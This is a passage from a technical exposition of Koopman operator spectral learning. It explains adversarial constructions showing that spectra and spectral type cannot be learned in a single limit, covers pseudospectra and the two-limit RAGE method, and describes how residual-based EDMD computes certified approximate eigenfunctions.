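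However, a procedure can control error in one direction. If it finds an observable of size 1 that K multiplies by λ up to an error of ε, further readings cannot overturn that finding. For volume-preserving systems, the true spectrum must then have a point within ε of λ. With a bound on the steepness, the procedure can compute ε reliably and so certify that every point it reports is close to the spectrum.

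To certify that nothing is missing, a procedure would have to rule out approximate eigenfunctions among infinitely many observables, including those confined to regions it has not yet examined. The identity map shows why this is impossible. Any procedure that certified {1} as the complete spectrum after finitely many readings would also do so for a slightly twisted map, for which {1} misses nearly the whole circle. A researcher can therefore show that a system has a certain rhythm, but cannot in general show from such data that it has no others. Colbrook's slides call these two guarantees "trust output" and "covers spectrum", and only the first is available for this class.

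### How common such maps are

Colbrook and colleagues deny that their adversarial systems are rare. The abstract of a talk by Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko, *Navigating Limits in Learning Complex Systems*, makes the stronger claim that certain adversarial dynamics resist learning "with high probability". Colbrook's slides use the same phrase about adversaries, next to a related theorem on maps of an interval.

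The theorem about the disc cannot support a claim about frequency, because its only probabilities are those of the coin tosses. The limit maps in its proof are very special, as a short argument shows. If some state visits n different places in its first n steps, counting the starting point, then a small enough disc around it also moves through n regions that do not overlap, because F is continuous. For any λ on the unit circle, let an observable equal 1 on the starting disc, λ on the next region, λ² on the one after that, and so on, and 0 outside all the regions. K multiplies this observable by λ except at the two ends of the chain. When the observable is scaled to size 1, the error is at most 2/√n, which is 0.01 for n = 40,000.

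So if there are such states for every n, the spectrum is the whole unit circle. The only exceptions are maps that return every state to its starting point within some fixed number of steps N. The half turn and all its disguised versions are exceptions with N = 2, but an arbitrarily small twist is enough to stop them from being exceptions. A procedure that ignores the data and outputs a growing number of evenly spaced points on the unit circle would converge to the right answer for every map in the class except these.

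That procedure would be useless in practice, since it provides no eigenfunctions and gives no information about the particular system. But it shows that the theorem allows a procedure that fails only on very unusual maps. The argument that the obstacle is widespread depends on how easily the construction extends to other settings. One can put the twists around a point other than the centre, and Colbrook and colleagues note that the mechanism also works in higher dimensions and on other state spaces.

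Many physical models also lack the infinitely steep centre of the proof's adversarial map. If smooth equations govern a system on a bounded state space, the steepness of one step is finite. But researchers who have only recordings often do not know how large that steepness is, so they cannot tell how far to trust the averages they have computed.

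## The second obstacle: patterns that are not independent of one another

A known bound on the steepness of F makes the spectrum learnable on the disc, but not for some other systems. Colbrook and colleagues prove the same impossibility for smooth, invertible maps of the interval from 0 to 1, even when all the maps obey one known bound on steepness. Unlike the maps of the disc, these maps squeeze some parts of the state space and stretch others. The Koopman operator K can then be non-normal, meaning that its eigenfunctions are not at right angles to one another. The paper labels this difficulty C2, and the University of Cambridge describes it as patterns that can be "hidden or hard to distinguish".

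### When a small error misleads

Two observables f and g are at right angles if f times the complex conjugate of g averages to zero over all states. In an invertible, measure-preserving system, eigenfunctions with different eigenvalues are always at right angles. To see why, suppose f and g are eigenfunctions with different eigenvalues λ and μ. The system leaves the average unchanged from one step to the next, but each step also multiplies it by λ times the conjugate of μ. Since λ and μ are different points on the unit circle, that number is not 1, so the average must be zero.

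Whether eigenfunctions are at right angles to one another matters when a procedure tests whether some λ is close to the spectrum. The procedure looks for an observable with a small residual, which is the size of the error in treating it as an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ. Suppose an observable of size 1 is a sum of eigenfunctions at right angles, and every eigenvalue is at least 0.01 away from λ. Each part of the sum then contributes an error of at least 0.01 times its size. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of these errors add up, so the residual is at least 0.01. A smaller residual therefore proves that an eigenvalue lies within 0.01 of λ.

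If the eigenfunctions are nearly parallel, the errors can cancel instead. This can happen even with a small matrix, using pairs of numbers in place of observables. The matrix with rows (0.99, 1) and (0, 0.98) turns the pair (a, b) into (0.99a + b, 0.98b). Its eigenvalues are 0.99 and 0.98, and their eigenvectors, (1, 0) and (1, −0.01), are just over half a degree apart. The matrix turns the pair (1, 0.01) into (1, 0.0098), so testing λ = 1 with this pair gives a residual of only 0.0002. But the nearest eigenvalue is 0.01 away, fifty times the residual.

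The pair (1, 0.01) is twice the first eigenvector minus the second, so after n steps its first number is 2 · 0.99ⁿ − 0.98ⁿ. After ten steps this is still 0.992, and an observer could easily mistake it for a constant, but after 200 steps it has fallen to about 0.25. The pair (0, 1) is more misleading. Its first number climbs to about 25 by step 69 before falling back towards zero, so a recording of the first 60 steps would show only growth, even though every starting pair eventually decays to zero. Colbrook and colleagues describe C2 as the difficulty of telling data about a passing phase from data about what comes after it.

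Non-normality can also come from the computation. *An Introductory Guide to Koopman Learning* (Colbrook, Drmač and Horning, 2025) notes that the finite matrix in EDMD may lack a full set of eigenvectors even when K itself does not. The shortened shift is an extreme case, since all its eigenvectors point in one direction, however many cells it has.

### The pseudospectrum

For a given ε, the pseudospectrum is the set of all λ for which some observable of size 1 has a residual of at most ε, or as close to ε as one likes. As ε goes to zero, this set shrinks to the spectrum. In a measure-preserving system it consists of exactly the points within ε of the spectrum, but in a non-normal system it can extend much further. For the small matrix, the pseudospectrum at ε = 0.0002 includes the number 1.

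The pseudospectrum also shows how far a small change to the operator can move its eigenvalues. Replacing the zero in the matrix with 0.0002 makes 1 an exact eigenvalue. *Rigorous data-driven computation of spectral properties of Koopman operators for dynamical systems* (2021) recommends using pseudospectra to find out which regions of a computed spectrum are trustworthy and to detect transient behaviour that the spectrum does not capture.

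Such behaviour also appears outside constructed examples. Colbrook and colleagues computed pseudospectra from monthly records of sea surface height in the Northern Hemisphere since 1950. They found strong signs of non-normality, which they attribute to short-lived behaviour and long-term trends in the data.

### A map that drifts from one end to the other

The maps in the interval proof are simple. One of them is

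F(x) = x/0.9 for x up to 0.45,
F(x) = x + 0.05 for x between 0.45 and 0.5,
F(x) = 0.1 + 0.9x for x from 0.5 upwards.

The endpoints 0 and 1 stay fixed, and every other state moves right toward 1. There is no chaos or oscillation.

Applying F repeatedly to 0.5 gives 0.55, 0.595, 0.6355 and so on. These points cut the right half of the interval into pieces, each 0.9 times as long as the one before. Mirror-image points cut the left half into pieces that get shorter towards 0. The piece from 0.5 to 0.55 is piece 0, the next one on the right is piece 1, and the one just left of the middle is piece −1. F maps each piece exactly onto the next.

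Every map in the class has such a division, but the ratio between neighbouring pieces may vary along the interval. All the maps share a bound of 1 + δ on the slopes of F and its inverse, for some fixed δ greater than zero. The versions made of straight segments are affine interval exchange maps, a well-studied family.

### A whole ring of eigenvalues

The division into pieces makes it easy to write down eigenfunctions. For any nonzero complex number z, let g equal zⁿ everywhere on piece n. A state in piece n moves to piece n + 1, where g equals zⁿ⁺¹, so Kg = zg.

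The only condition on z is that g has a finite size, which means that the sum of |z|²ⁿ times the length of piece n must be finite. In the example, each step to the right multiplies the terms by 0.9|z|², so the sum over that side is finite if |z| is less than 1/√0.9, about 1.054. Each step to the left multiplies them by 0.9/|z|², so the sum over that side is finite if |z| is greater than √0.9, about 0.949. Every z whose distance from zero is between these two values is an eigenvalue.

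The spectrum cannot extend further out. F shrinks lengths to no less than 0.9 times their original value, so K enlarges the average square of an observable by a factor of at most 1/0.9, and its size by a factor of at most 1.054. The same argument for the inverse map gives the inner edge. The spectrum is therefore the ring between radii 0.949 and 1.054, including its edges.

If the eigenfunctions were all at right angles to one another, there could not be a full ring of eigenvalues. Any set of mutually perpendicular observables on the interval can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a ring has too many points to be numbered this way. Here the eigenfunctions for z = 1 and z = 1.01 are only about 8 degrees apart.

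Lemma 2.11 in the supplement covers ratios that vary. If the ratio on the right converges to a limit α below 1, the spectrum contains the ring between radii √α and 1/√α. The spectrum is exactly this ring when F is made of straight segments, but may extend slightly beyond it when F is curved inside the pieces.

Changing finitely many pieces changes only finitely many terms of the sum, which cannot make a finite sum infinite. Apart from readings at the two endpoints, which are the same for every map, any finite set of readings lies in finitely many pieces. So no finite set of readings gives any firm information about α.

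### Switching the ratio out of sight

The adversary uses two ratios, such as 0.9 and 0.91. The ratio 0.91 gives a slightly thinner ring, from about 0.954 to 1.048.

Suppose a procedure without coin tosses converges on every map in the class, and that it reads the map with ratio 0.9. This map's ring begins at 0.949, so at some stage n₁ the output must contain a point less than 0.950 from zero. By then the procedure has read only finitely many pieces of F. A new map keeps those pieces and uses the ratio 0.91 beyond them, at both ends of the interval. On this map the procedure reads the same values up to stage n₁, so it gives the same output at that stage.

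But the new map's ring begins at 0.954, so at some later stage n₂ every point of the output must be more than 0.952 from zero. The adversary then switches back to 0.9 beyond the last piece read so far, waits for a point closer to zero than 0.950, switches to 0.91 again, and repeats this forever. Each piece changes only finitely often, so the construction has a limit F. On F, the output contains a point closer to zero than 0.950 at stages n₁, n₃, n₅ and so on, and no point closer than 0.952 at the stages between them. The output therefore never converges to any set, so the proof does not require the spectrum of F.

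For a randomised procedure, each swing happens with a probability above one half, and the argument used for the disc gives the same limit on the guarantee. Even exact readings do not help here, because the maps agree wherever the procedure has taken readings.

Each switch creates one unusual ratio, so the bound on steepness still needs checking. Every piece takes up 10 per cent of the length remaining before the endpoint when the ratio is 0.9, and 9 per cent when it is 0.91. If 1 unit of length remains, the last piece before a switch to 0.91 takes 0.1 and leaves 0.9, and the next piece takes 9 per cent of that, or 0.081. The ratio of the second piece to the first is 0.81. At a switch back to 0.9, the corresponding ratio is about 1.011. On the left side of the interval the slopes are the reciprocals of these numbers, so the steepest slope of F or its inverse is 1/0.81, about 1.235. All the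 maps therefore obey a bound of 1.25, which corresponds to δ = 0.25. Ratios closer to 1 make the construction work for any δ above zero.

### Smooth except at the ends

The paper also states the theorem for smooth maps, which are made by rounding off the corners where the straight segments meet. But the limit map is smooth only inside the interval. Near 1, its slope keeps changing between about 0.9 and 0.91, so it has no slope at 1.

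The theorem needs this exception. If the slope were continuous at both endpoints too, the slope at 1 would be α. A procedure could then estimate α by reading F at points closer and closer to 1, and its estimates of the ring would converge in a single limit. As with the centre of the disc, the difficulty arises at isolated points.

The region that matters is also extremely small. With a ratio of 0.9, a state that starts at 0.5 is within about 10⁻¹⁴ of the endpoint, 1, after 300 steps. No real sensor could distinguish that state from 1, and changing the ratio beyond that point would make no visible difference to any forecast of the state. It would still change the spectrum, as a tiny twist in the disc does.

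### From residuals to distances

As on the disc, the bound on steepness lets a procedure compute residuals reliably, but on the interval the procedure cannot determine from a residual how far λ is from the spectrum.

A map with ratio 0.9 up to piece 3,000 and 0.91 from there on has a ring that ends at 1.048, so λ = 1.05 lies outside it by about 0.0017. If g equals 1.05ⁿ on every piece n up to 3,000 and 0 beyond that, K multiplies g by 1.05 everywhere except on piece 3,000. When g is scaled to size 1, the residual is less than a millionth. Moving the switch further out brings the residual arbitrarily close to zero, but λ stays just as far from the spectrum. Therefore, no single rule for converting residuals into distances can hold for the whole class.

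Turning a residual into a bound on the distance to the spectrum requires some control of non-normality. If a system preserves measure, the smallest possible residual at λ equals the distance from λ to the spectrum. More generally, Colbrook and colleagues ask for a known function that turns a residual into an upper bound on the distance. For the small matrix, multiplying by about 200 is enough. Such a function exists for every system in their setting, but someone who has only data may not know it. Colbrook and colleagues note that it is known for some systems that lose energy.

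The main-text passage that pairs C1 with the wrong remedy also does so for C2. It gives the remedy for C2 as a modulus of continuity, which is already known for every map in this class. The paper's methods section and supplement give the correct pairing.

### What a fixed tolerance still allows

For any fixed ε, a procedure given the bound on steepness can find the pseudospectrum of every map in the class in a single limit. It tests a grid of λ values with a growing dictionary and keeps those for which it finds an observable with a residual below ε.

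The adversary can force the procedure to add points to this output but never to remove them, so the output cannot swing back and forth. As on the disc, later readings cannot overturn a small residual once the procedure has found it. Switching the ratio from 0.9 to 0.91 removes 1.05 from the spectrum, but if the procedure has already found a residual below ε at 1.05, that number stays in the pseudospectrum.

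The hard step is letting ε go to zero. If ε shrinks too quickly as the data grow, the procedure throws out genuine points of the spectrum before its dictionary is rich enough to confirm them. How slowly ε has to shrink depends on the map. The theorem implies that no rule for choosing ε works for every map, even if the rule adapts to the readings.

Short-term forecasts may not need this step. The number 1 is not an eigenvalue of the small matrix. But if we treat it as one and predict that the first number of the pair (1, 0.01) will stay constant, the prediction is off by less than 1 per cent after ten steps.

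## Telling regular rhythms from chaotic motion

When a system preserves volume and its steepness has a known bound, a single-limit algorithm can find its whole spectrum. But the spectrum alone does not show whether the system has lasting rhythms, as in a rotation of the circle by an irrational fraction of a full turn, or a continuous spectrum, as on a disc whose rings turn by different angles. Mathematicians call this distinction the spectral type. An observable may be a sum of eigenfunctions, belong entirely to the continuous spectrum, or combine the two.

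Colbrook and colleagues prove that no single-limit algorithm can determine the spectral type from data for every system, even within a class of very well-behaved ones. Their Theorem 2.12 concerns smooth, invertible, area-preserving maps of the torus (the surface of a doughnut) for which neither the map nor its inverse stretches any distance by more than a factor of 2. Even when given this bound, no single-limit algorithm can decide for every such map whether there is any eigenvalue other than 1, the eigenvalue of every constant observable. Nor can any such algorithm find, for every map, the set of eigenvalues together with any points they approach arbitrarily closely. Randomised algorithms cannot guarantee a success probability above one half.

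### Circles that slide past one another

A point on the torus has two angles, x and y, each running from 0 to 2π. The maps in the proof have the form

F(x, y) = (x, y + f(x)).

Each circle of constant x turns by its own angle f(x), like a ring of the disc. The function f is smooth, starts at 0, never decreases, and reaches a full turn when x has gone once around. Its average slope is therefore 1, and F satisfies the bound on steepness as long as the slope of f never exceeds 1.5.

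Like that disc, all these maps have the whole unit circle as their spectrum, so a procedure could output the right spectrum without reading any data. But the eigenvalues depend on whether f has flat stretches.

If f is strictly increasing, the only eigenvalue is 1. This is because, as on the disc, a pattern that varies around the circles can fit a single λ only on isolated circles.

Suppose that f has the same value c from x = a to x = b. Let g equal exp(ijy) in that strip and 0 elsewhere. Every circle in the strip turns by c, so Kg = exp(ijc) · g, and exp(ijc) is an eigenvalue for every j. (The preprint's supplement has exp(ijx) in this eigenfunction, but F leaves exp(ijx) unchanged, and the calculation requires exp(ijy).) If c is 3 radians, which is an irrational fraction of a turn, the eigenvalues come arbitrarily close to every point of the unit circle. Within this family, then, there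 is an eigenvalue other than 1 exactly when f is constant on some interval, with a value strictly between 0 and 2π.

### A slope too slight to measure

Finitely many readings cannot distinguish a flat stretch from a very slight slope. Suppose f equals 3 between x = 3 and x = 3.5 on one map, while on another it rises across the same strip from half a millionth of a radian below 3 to half a millionth above. A reading with n = 20 may be off by almost a millionth, so 3 is a valid reading of either map anywhere in the strip. More precise readings would reveal this slope, but not a slighter one.

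On the flat map, the pattern exp(iy) in the strip keeps its rhythm forever. On the sloping map, the two edges of the strip drift apart by a millionth of a radian per step. They are 0.1 radians apart after 100,000 steps, but after ten million steps the gap is 10 radians, more than one and a half turns, and the pattern has smeared out.

The adversary uses this to make any deterministic procedure change its answer infinitely often. It starts with an f that rises strictly, so the procedure must answer "no" at some stage. All the readings taken by then lie below some r < 2π. The adversary then puts a flat stretch between r and 2π and waits for the procedure to answer "yes". Next it tilts the stretch so slightly that every earlier reading remains valid, which makes "no" the right answer again. It repeats this with flat stretches ever closer to 2π. In the limit f rises strictly everywhere, so the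 only eigenvalue is 1, but the procedure answers "yes" at infinitely many stages. The same construction works for the set of eigenvalues, with outputs that keep approaching −1 and moving away from it. For randomised procedures, the probability argument is the same as for the interval.

The tolerance of the readings matters in this family because f never falls, so two exactly equal readings at different heights of x would prove that f is flat between them. But exact readings would not make the whole class solvable, since an f that wiggles very slightly up and down through the same values also has no flat stretch.

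On the disc and the interval, the limit map is not smooth at certain isolated points, but here it can be smooth everywhere. One way to achieve this is to choose f so that its slope and all its higher derivatives go to zero towards both ends. The flat stretches near 2π then require only tiny changes. Assuming smoothness therefore no longer excludes the adversary's map.

For a single known system, a proof can sometimes distinguish regular rhythms from chaotic motion. Colbrook and colleagues cite a proof for the Lorenz system, a simplified three-equation model of convection that is a standard example of chaos. It shows that the only eigenvalue is 1 on the set of states into which the system settles.

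### What this means for autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each state into a few numbers, called latent coordinates, and reconstructs the state from them. Researchers who study dynamical systems often train one so that each time step multiplies the latent coordinates by a fixed matrix A. If this worked exactly, they could forecast the system using only powers of this small matrix.

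Exact coordinates of this kind contain eigenfunctions. Let h(x) be the list of latent coordinates of the state x, with h(F(x)) = A h(x), and let w be a row of numbers with wA = λw. After one step, the observable w · h(x) becomes wA h(x) = λ w · h(x), so it is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ unless it is zero. In a measure-preserving system where 1 is the only eigenvalue, no such coordinate can change. Conversely, any eigenfunction with an eigenvalue other than 1 is a latent coordinate that moves linearly. Asking whether useful exact coordinates exist is therefore the same as asking the theorem's yes/no question.

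A falling training error does not show that a system has regular rhythms. When f(x) = x, the system has no exact coordinates that move. If exp(iy) is confined to a strip of width 0.1 and scaled to size 1, the error of a one-step forecast is at most 0.05, and a strip of width 0.01 reduces this limit to 0.005. A larger network can represent narrower strips, so its error can keep falling towards zero even though there is no exact coordinate for it to approach. The coordinates also describe less and less of the system, since a strip of width 0.01 covers only about 0.16 per cent of the torus.

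Colbrook and colleagues write in their introduction that learning finite-dimensional linear representations, for example with autoencoders, "remain[s] unsolvable" even for smooth systems on simple surfaces. That is too broad unless it refers to learning exact representations in a single limit, with a guarantee for the whole class of systems. An autoencoder may still find coordinates that are good enough for a given forecast. The theorem also allows it to find exact coordinates when they exist, but in general there can be no guarantee that they are exact.

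Their alternative is to look for approximate eigenfunctions and state the error ε, which a single-limit algorithm can verify for this class. This resolves the problem of the slightly sloping strip, because exp(iy) there has an error of at most half a millionth with λ = exp(3i), whether or not f is flat. The forecast error after 1,000 steps is at most 0.0005. In *Adversarial Dynamics and Barriers in Operator Learning*, Colbrook (2025) credits verifying approximate eigenfunctions with practical gains in forecasting.

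### Waiting for the chaotic part to leave

Two successive limits are enough to separate eigenfunctions from the continuous spectrum. The method comes from quantum mechanics, where an electron bound to an atom stays mostly within some finite region, while a free electron eventually leaves every such region. The RAGE theorem, named after Ruelle, Amrein, Georgescu and Enss, makes this distinction precise. For Koopman operators, an observable replaces the electron, and the set of functions that a finite dictionary can express replaces the region.

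Let Pₙ be the operation that keeps the part of an observable that the first n dictionary observables can express and discards the rest. For an invertible, measure-preserving system, the theorem gives the squared size of the part of g made up of eigenfunctions as

lim (n → ∞) lim (L → ∞) 1/(2L + 1) · Σ ‖PₙKˡg‖²,

where the sum runs over all whole numbers l from −L to L, and negative powers of K run the system backwards. The time average comes first. For a fixed dictionary, it shows how much of g stays within reach over a very long time. The dictionary then grows, so that it can express more and more of the eigenfunctions.

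Averaging over time is necessary because the continuous part's overlap with a fixed observable may not settle to zero. In systems with an absolutely continuous spectrum, the overlap with any fixed observable does fade to zero. In systems with a singular continuous spectrum, it may keep returning, but so rarely that its average still goes to zero.

The map with f(x) = x shows how this works. One step turns exp(iy) into exp(i(x + y)), the next gives exp(i(2x + y)), and after l steps the result is exp(i(lx + y)). These observables behave like the endless row of cells whose contents move one place at each step. Take as the dictionary all exp(i(kx + jy)) with k and j between −n and n. The operation Pₙ keeps the moving observable while l is between −n and n, and removes it completely at all other times. For L of at least n, the average is therefore

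(2n + 1)/(2L + 1).

With n = 100 and L = 10,000, this is about 0.01. As L grows with n fixed, it goes to zero, which is correct because exp(iy) has no part made up of eigenfunctions. If all circles instead turned by 3 radians, exp(iy) would always stay in the dictionary and the average would be exactly 1.

### Why the order matters

If n goes to infinity first in the same example, the dictionary eventually contains every observable in the sum. The average is then 1 for every L, which wrongly implies that exp(iy) is made up entirely of eigenfunctions. The average is also 1 if both grow with n equal to L, but it approaches one half if L equals 2n. The result therefore depends on how n and L grow relative to each other, even though the system is the same.

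Letting L grow much faster than n, for example as n², gives the right answer for f(x) = x, but it can fail for a long time on the map where f rises by only a millionth of a radian across the strip from 3 to 3.5. If f were flat there, the strip would contribute its share of the torus, about 0.08, to the result for exp(iy). With the slight slope, it should contribute nothing. But the pattern in the strip changes so slowly that the dictionary can still represent it for roughly 500,000 · n steps. With n = 100 and L = 10,000, the strip therefore still contributes about 0.08. The rule L = n² starts to correct this only when n is well above 500,000, and a slighter slope would delay the correction further. The theorem implies that no rule for increasing n and L together answers the yes/no question for every map in the class.

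Colbrook and colleagues turn the formula into a yes/no test in Supplementary Algorithm 7. The algorithm takes the first n observables from a list that comes arbitrarily close to every observable. For each one, it computes the size of the part made up of eigenfunctions with eigenvalues other than 1, then takes the largest result. It answers "no" if this result is at most 1/4 and "yes" if it is at least 1/2. Otherwise, it keeps its previous answer. As L grows, the largest result converges, so it cannot keep moving between the two ranges, and the answer settles. If 1 is the only eigenvalue, the answer settles on "no" for every n. If there is another eigenvalue, some observable on the list is close enough to one of its eigenfunctions to push the largest result above 1/2 once n is large enough, so the answer settles on "yes".

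Supplementary Algorithm 6 is supposed to supply the individual results, but its pseudocode in the preprint does not carry out the formula. It replaces K with an n-by-n matrix that preserves the size of every observable, so averaging the sizes after repeated multiplication by that matrix has no effect. Taken literally, the pseudocode would treat exp(iy) as almost entirely regular when f(x) = x. The methods section's version for a fluid flow avoids this problem because it shifts the recorded data in time instead of using such a matrix.

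### A fluid that turns chaotic

Colbrook and colleagues tested the two-limit method on simulations of lid-driven cavity flow, in which a sliding lid drags along the fluid in a square box. The lid moves fastest in the middle and not at all at the corners. The flow becomes more irregular as its Reynolds number, the ratio of inertial to viscous effects, rises.

For each Reynolds number, they used 20,000 snapshots taken 0.1 seconds apart, after the flow had settled into its long-term behaviour. The observable was the total kinetic energy minus its average, which removes the constant part with eigenvalue 1. The dictionary consisted of n copies of the energy record, each delayed by a different number of steps. They shifted the record by l steps, fitted it as closely as possible with the n copies, and averaged the squared size of the fit. A few delayed copies can reproduce a periodic record after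 any shift. A chaotic record gradually becomes less correlated with its past, so the fit gets worse as the shift grows.

The flow is steady up to a Reynolds number of 10,000. Just above that it becomes periodic, with a single basic frequency and its multiples. From about 15,000 it is quasiperiodic, meaning it combines two basic frequencies and never exactly repeats. These frequencies fall as the Reynolds number rises. Around 18,000, the share of the kinetic energy in the continuous spectrum jumps to a few per cent, then keeps growing. By 22,000 no quasiperiodic part remains and the flow is fully chaotic.

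The eigenfunctions match this sequence. At 13,000, the flow's long-term states form a closed loop, and the eigenfunction for λ² oscillates twice as fast along it as the one for λ. At 16,000, the states form a torus, and the eigenfunctions for two basic eigenvalues mark the directions in which the motion is regular. The flow at 19,000 is harder to analyze because it combines two basic frequencies with a weak chaotic part. For this case, Colbrook and colleagues started with 20 delayed copies of the energy, removed the continuous part, and computed the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions of what was left.

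However, the record covers only 2,000 seconds, so it cannot reliably separate frequencies that differ by much less than 0.0005 cycles per second. A rhythm that slowly loses its regularity over many hours would look like an eigenvalue. The values extracted at 19,000 are therefore good evidence of rhythms that last throughout the record, but the data cannot show that these rhythms last forever.

Earlier work found the same overall pattern. *Study of dynamics in post-transient flows using Koopman mode decomposition* (Hassan Arbabi and Igor Mezić, 2017) describes mixed flows with both kinds of spectrum and a fully chaotic flow with no eigenvalue other than 1. *Spectral analysis of mixing in 2D high-Reynolds flows* (2019) also places the start of the mixed regime at about 18,000. This agreement supports the new method of analysis but does not independently check the simulations, because Arbabi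 also supplied the cavity flow data for the new study.

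## The algorithm that works when two conditions hold

Supplementary Algorithm 1 of Colbrook and colleagues finds the spectrum in a single limit when a system preserves volume and its steepness has a known bound. It uses the same snapshots as the standard method, EDMD, but computes one more matrix and does not use any of the matrices' eigenvalues.

EDMD takes M snapshots (x, y) and a dictionary of N observables g₁, …, g_N. It computes two N-by-N matrices, whose entries are averages over the snapshots:

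G_ij = average of g_j(x) · ḡ_i(x),
A_ij = average of g_j(y) · ḡ_i(x).

The bar marks the complex conjugate. G measures how much the observables overlap with one another, and A measures how much each observable's value one step later overlaps with the observables' current values. EDMD estimates the spectrum as the eigenvalues of G⁻¹A.

This matrix approximates the Koopman operator K. When K acts on a combination of dictionary observables, the result may not be another such combination. EDMD replaces the result with the closest combination of dictionary observables and discards the difference, which causes the spurious eigenvalues.

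### The doubling map

The doubling map of the circle, F(x) = 2x, meets both conditions. Each step stretches distances by at most a factor of 2. The states that land in any arc come from two arcs, each half as long, so the map preserves measure even though it is not invertible.

K turns exp(ijx) into exp(2ijx). Suppose the dictionary contains these observables for every j from −1,000 to 1,000. Starting from j = 1, K moves along the chain 1, 2, 4, and so on up to 512, and then to 1,024, which is outside the dictionary. Since exp(1024ix) overlaps with nothing in the dictionary, EDMD replaces it with zero. Every other chain ends in the same way, so EDMD's matrix turns every observable except the constant into zero within ten steps. Its only eigenvalues are 0 and, for the constant, 1. (The version in the paper's supplement leaves out the constant and gives only 0.)

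The true spectrum is the unit circle. An unbroken chain behaves like the endless row of cells whose contents move one place at each step, so every λ on the circle has approximate eigenfunctions. K leaves the size of every observable unchanged, so the residual at z is at least the distance from |z| to 1, and no number off the circle has approximate eigenfunctions. At z = 0 the residual is 1 for every observable of size 1, so EDMD's main eigenvalue, 0, is as far from the spectrum as a point inside the circle can be. A larger dictionary lengthens the chains but leaves the eigenvalues at 0 and 1.

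EDMD's zero is meaningful, because after ten steps the moving observables no longer overlap with the dictionary, and the best forecast the dictionary can express is the long-run average. Colbrook and colleagues also mention an EDMD-based method by Oscar Bandtlow, Wolfram Just and Julia Slipantschuk that provably converges for expanding maps with analytic formulas. But in this example, EDMD fails to find the spectrum of K on all observables of finite size, even with perfect data. According to the supplement, similar examples exist among invertible maps.

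### A third matrix

The remedy is to measure what EDMD drops. Let g be the combination of dictionary observables with coefficients c. Expanding the square of the residual gives

‖Kg − zg‖² = c*(L − z̄A − zA* + |z|²G)c,

where the star marks the conjugate transpose and L is a third matrix of averages:

L_ij = average of g_j(y) · ḡ_i(y).

L requires no new measurements, because each snapshot already includes the later state y. L accounts for the full size of Kg, including any part the dictionary cannot express, so the formula gives the residual under K itself, even though the computer only handles an N-by-N matrix.

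For a dictionary of perpendicular observables of size 1, G is the identity matrix, and the smallest residual that any combination achieves at z is

h(z) = √σ(L − z̄A − zA* + |z|²G),

where σ is the smallest singular value of the matrix. If the observables overlap, one first has to recombine them into perpendicular ones. Otherwise a combination that nearly cancels itself out could have a small error merely because it is small.

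An example with the doubling map can be worked by hand, using a dictionary of just exp(ix) and exp(2ix). K maps exp(ix) to exp(2ix), and exp(2ix) to exp(4ix), which is outside the dictionary. G and L are both the identity, and A's only nonzero entry is a 1 below the diagonal, so EDMD's only eigenvalue is 0. At z = 0 the matrix in the formula is L, which gives h = 1. At z = 1/2 its rows are (1.25, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.25). Its smallest singular value is 0.75, and h is the square root of that, about 0.87. At z = 1 the rows are (2, −1) and (−1, 2), and h is 1 again.

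For a chain of n observables the same calculation gives

h(z)² = 1 + r² − 2r cos(π/(n + 1)),

where r is the distance of z from zero. The minimum lies on a ring of radius cos(π/(n + 1)), where h equals sin(π/(n + 1)). Two observables put the ring at radius 0.5, ten at 0.959 and a hundred at 0.9995. The corresponding values of h are 0.87, 0.28 and 0.031. The ring approaches the true spectrum, and h always overstates the remaining distance.

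The algorithm needs L because a combination can have a large residual even when A − zG sends it nearly to zero. *Resolvent-Based Singular-Value Diagnostics for Data-Driven Koopman Finite Sections* (2025) explains that the residual splits into two perpendicular parts, an error within the dictionary and a part that leaves it. A − zG contains only the first. For example, with ten observables in the chain and z = 1/2, A − zG sends one combination to zero with an error below 0.001. This combination gives the last observable the weight 1, the one before it 1/2, the one before that 1/4, and so on. But K sends the last observable out of the dictionary, and the true residual is about 0.87.

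### The search, step by step

At stage n, Supplementary Algorithm 1 does the following for a measure-preserving system:

1. It takes the first n observables of the dictionary and computes A and L from the snapshots, using the bound on steepness to keep the errors below a chosen level.
2. It lays a square grid of spacing 1/n over the complex plane, out to distance n from zero.
3. It computes h at every grid point.
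4. It skips the points where h is above 1/2. Around each remaining point z it searches all grid points within distance h(z) and keeps those where h is smallest.
5. It outputs the points it has kept. Each comes with its value of h as an error bound and with the combination of observables that achieves this value, which is the approximate eigenfunction.

The search works because h(z) is never less than the distance from z to the spectrum, so there is always a point of the spectrum within the search radius. As the dictionary grows, h falls towards the true distance. Near a point of the spectrum, h and the search radius both become small, and the algorithm keeps a grid point close by, so no part of the spectrum stays missing. False points don't persist either, because the error bounds of all the points the algorithm keeps go to zero.

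As on the disc, however, the bounds at any given stage cannot show that nothing is missing.

The grid points are independent, so many processors can share the work, but convergence can be slow. In the doubling map, a chain of a hundred observables ends at a frequency of 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹ oscillations around the circle, which no real data set could resolve.

### Where the bound on steepness enters

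The accuracy of h depends on the accuracy of the averages in its formula. Suppose the dictionary contains only exp(8ix) and the data come from eight evenly spaced states on the circle, starting at x = 0. At each state, exp(8ix) equals 1 both before and after one step of the doubling map. All three matrices therefore equal 1 and h(1) is 0, which would mean that K leaves exp(8ix) unchanged. But K turns it into exp(16ix), which is perpendicular to exp(8ix), and the true residual at z = 1 is √2.

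A bound on steepness reveals this error. The observable exp(8ix) changes by at most 8 per radian, and F stretches distances by at most a factor of 2. If every state lies within η of a measured one and the readings are off by at most η, using the nearest reading changes the observable's later value by at most 8 · (2 + 1) · η = 24η. For the eight states, η is π/8, so the bound is above 9, which is useless for a quantity of size 1. The algorithm would need about 7,500 evenly spaced states to reduce the bound to 0.01.

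The number of snapshots M limits the number of observables N because observables that vary faster need denser data, and the algorithm uses only as many as the data can support. Keeping the same spacing in every direction would take more than 400 billion states in three dimensions, so the worst-case bound is of little direct use for larger systems.

Random sampling needs much less data. If the measured states are independent random draws, the typical error of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, regardless of the dimension or how steep F is. Fassler, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Data Error Bounds for Approximating the Koopman Operator*, proved bounds at this rate for EDMD's matrix, including for systems with random motion. These bounds do not contradict the impossibility theorem for the disc, because that theorem covers procedures that read F at points from a fixed list. A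 computer does this when it draws numbers with finitely many digits, and an adversary can make F vary sharply between all the points that the computer is likely to draw. The theorem does not cover perfectly random real numbers or snapshots that someone else has drawn using them.

A single long recording does not consist of independent draws, so the rate does not apply to it automatically.

### Where measure preservation enters

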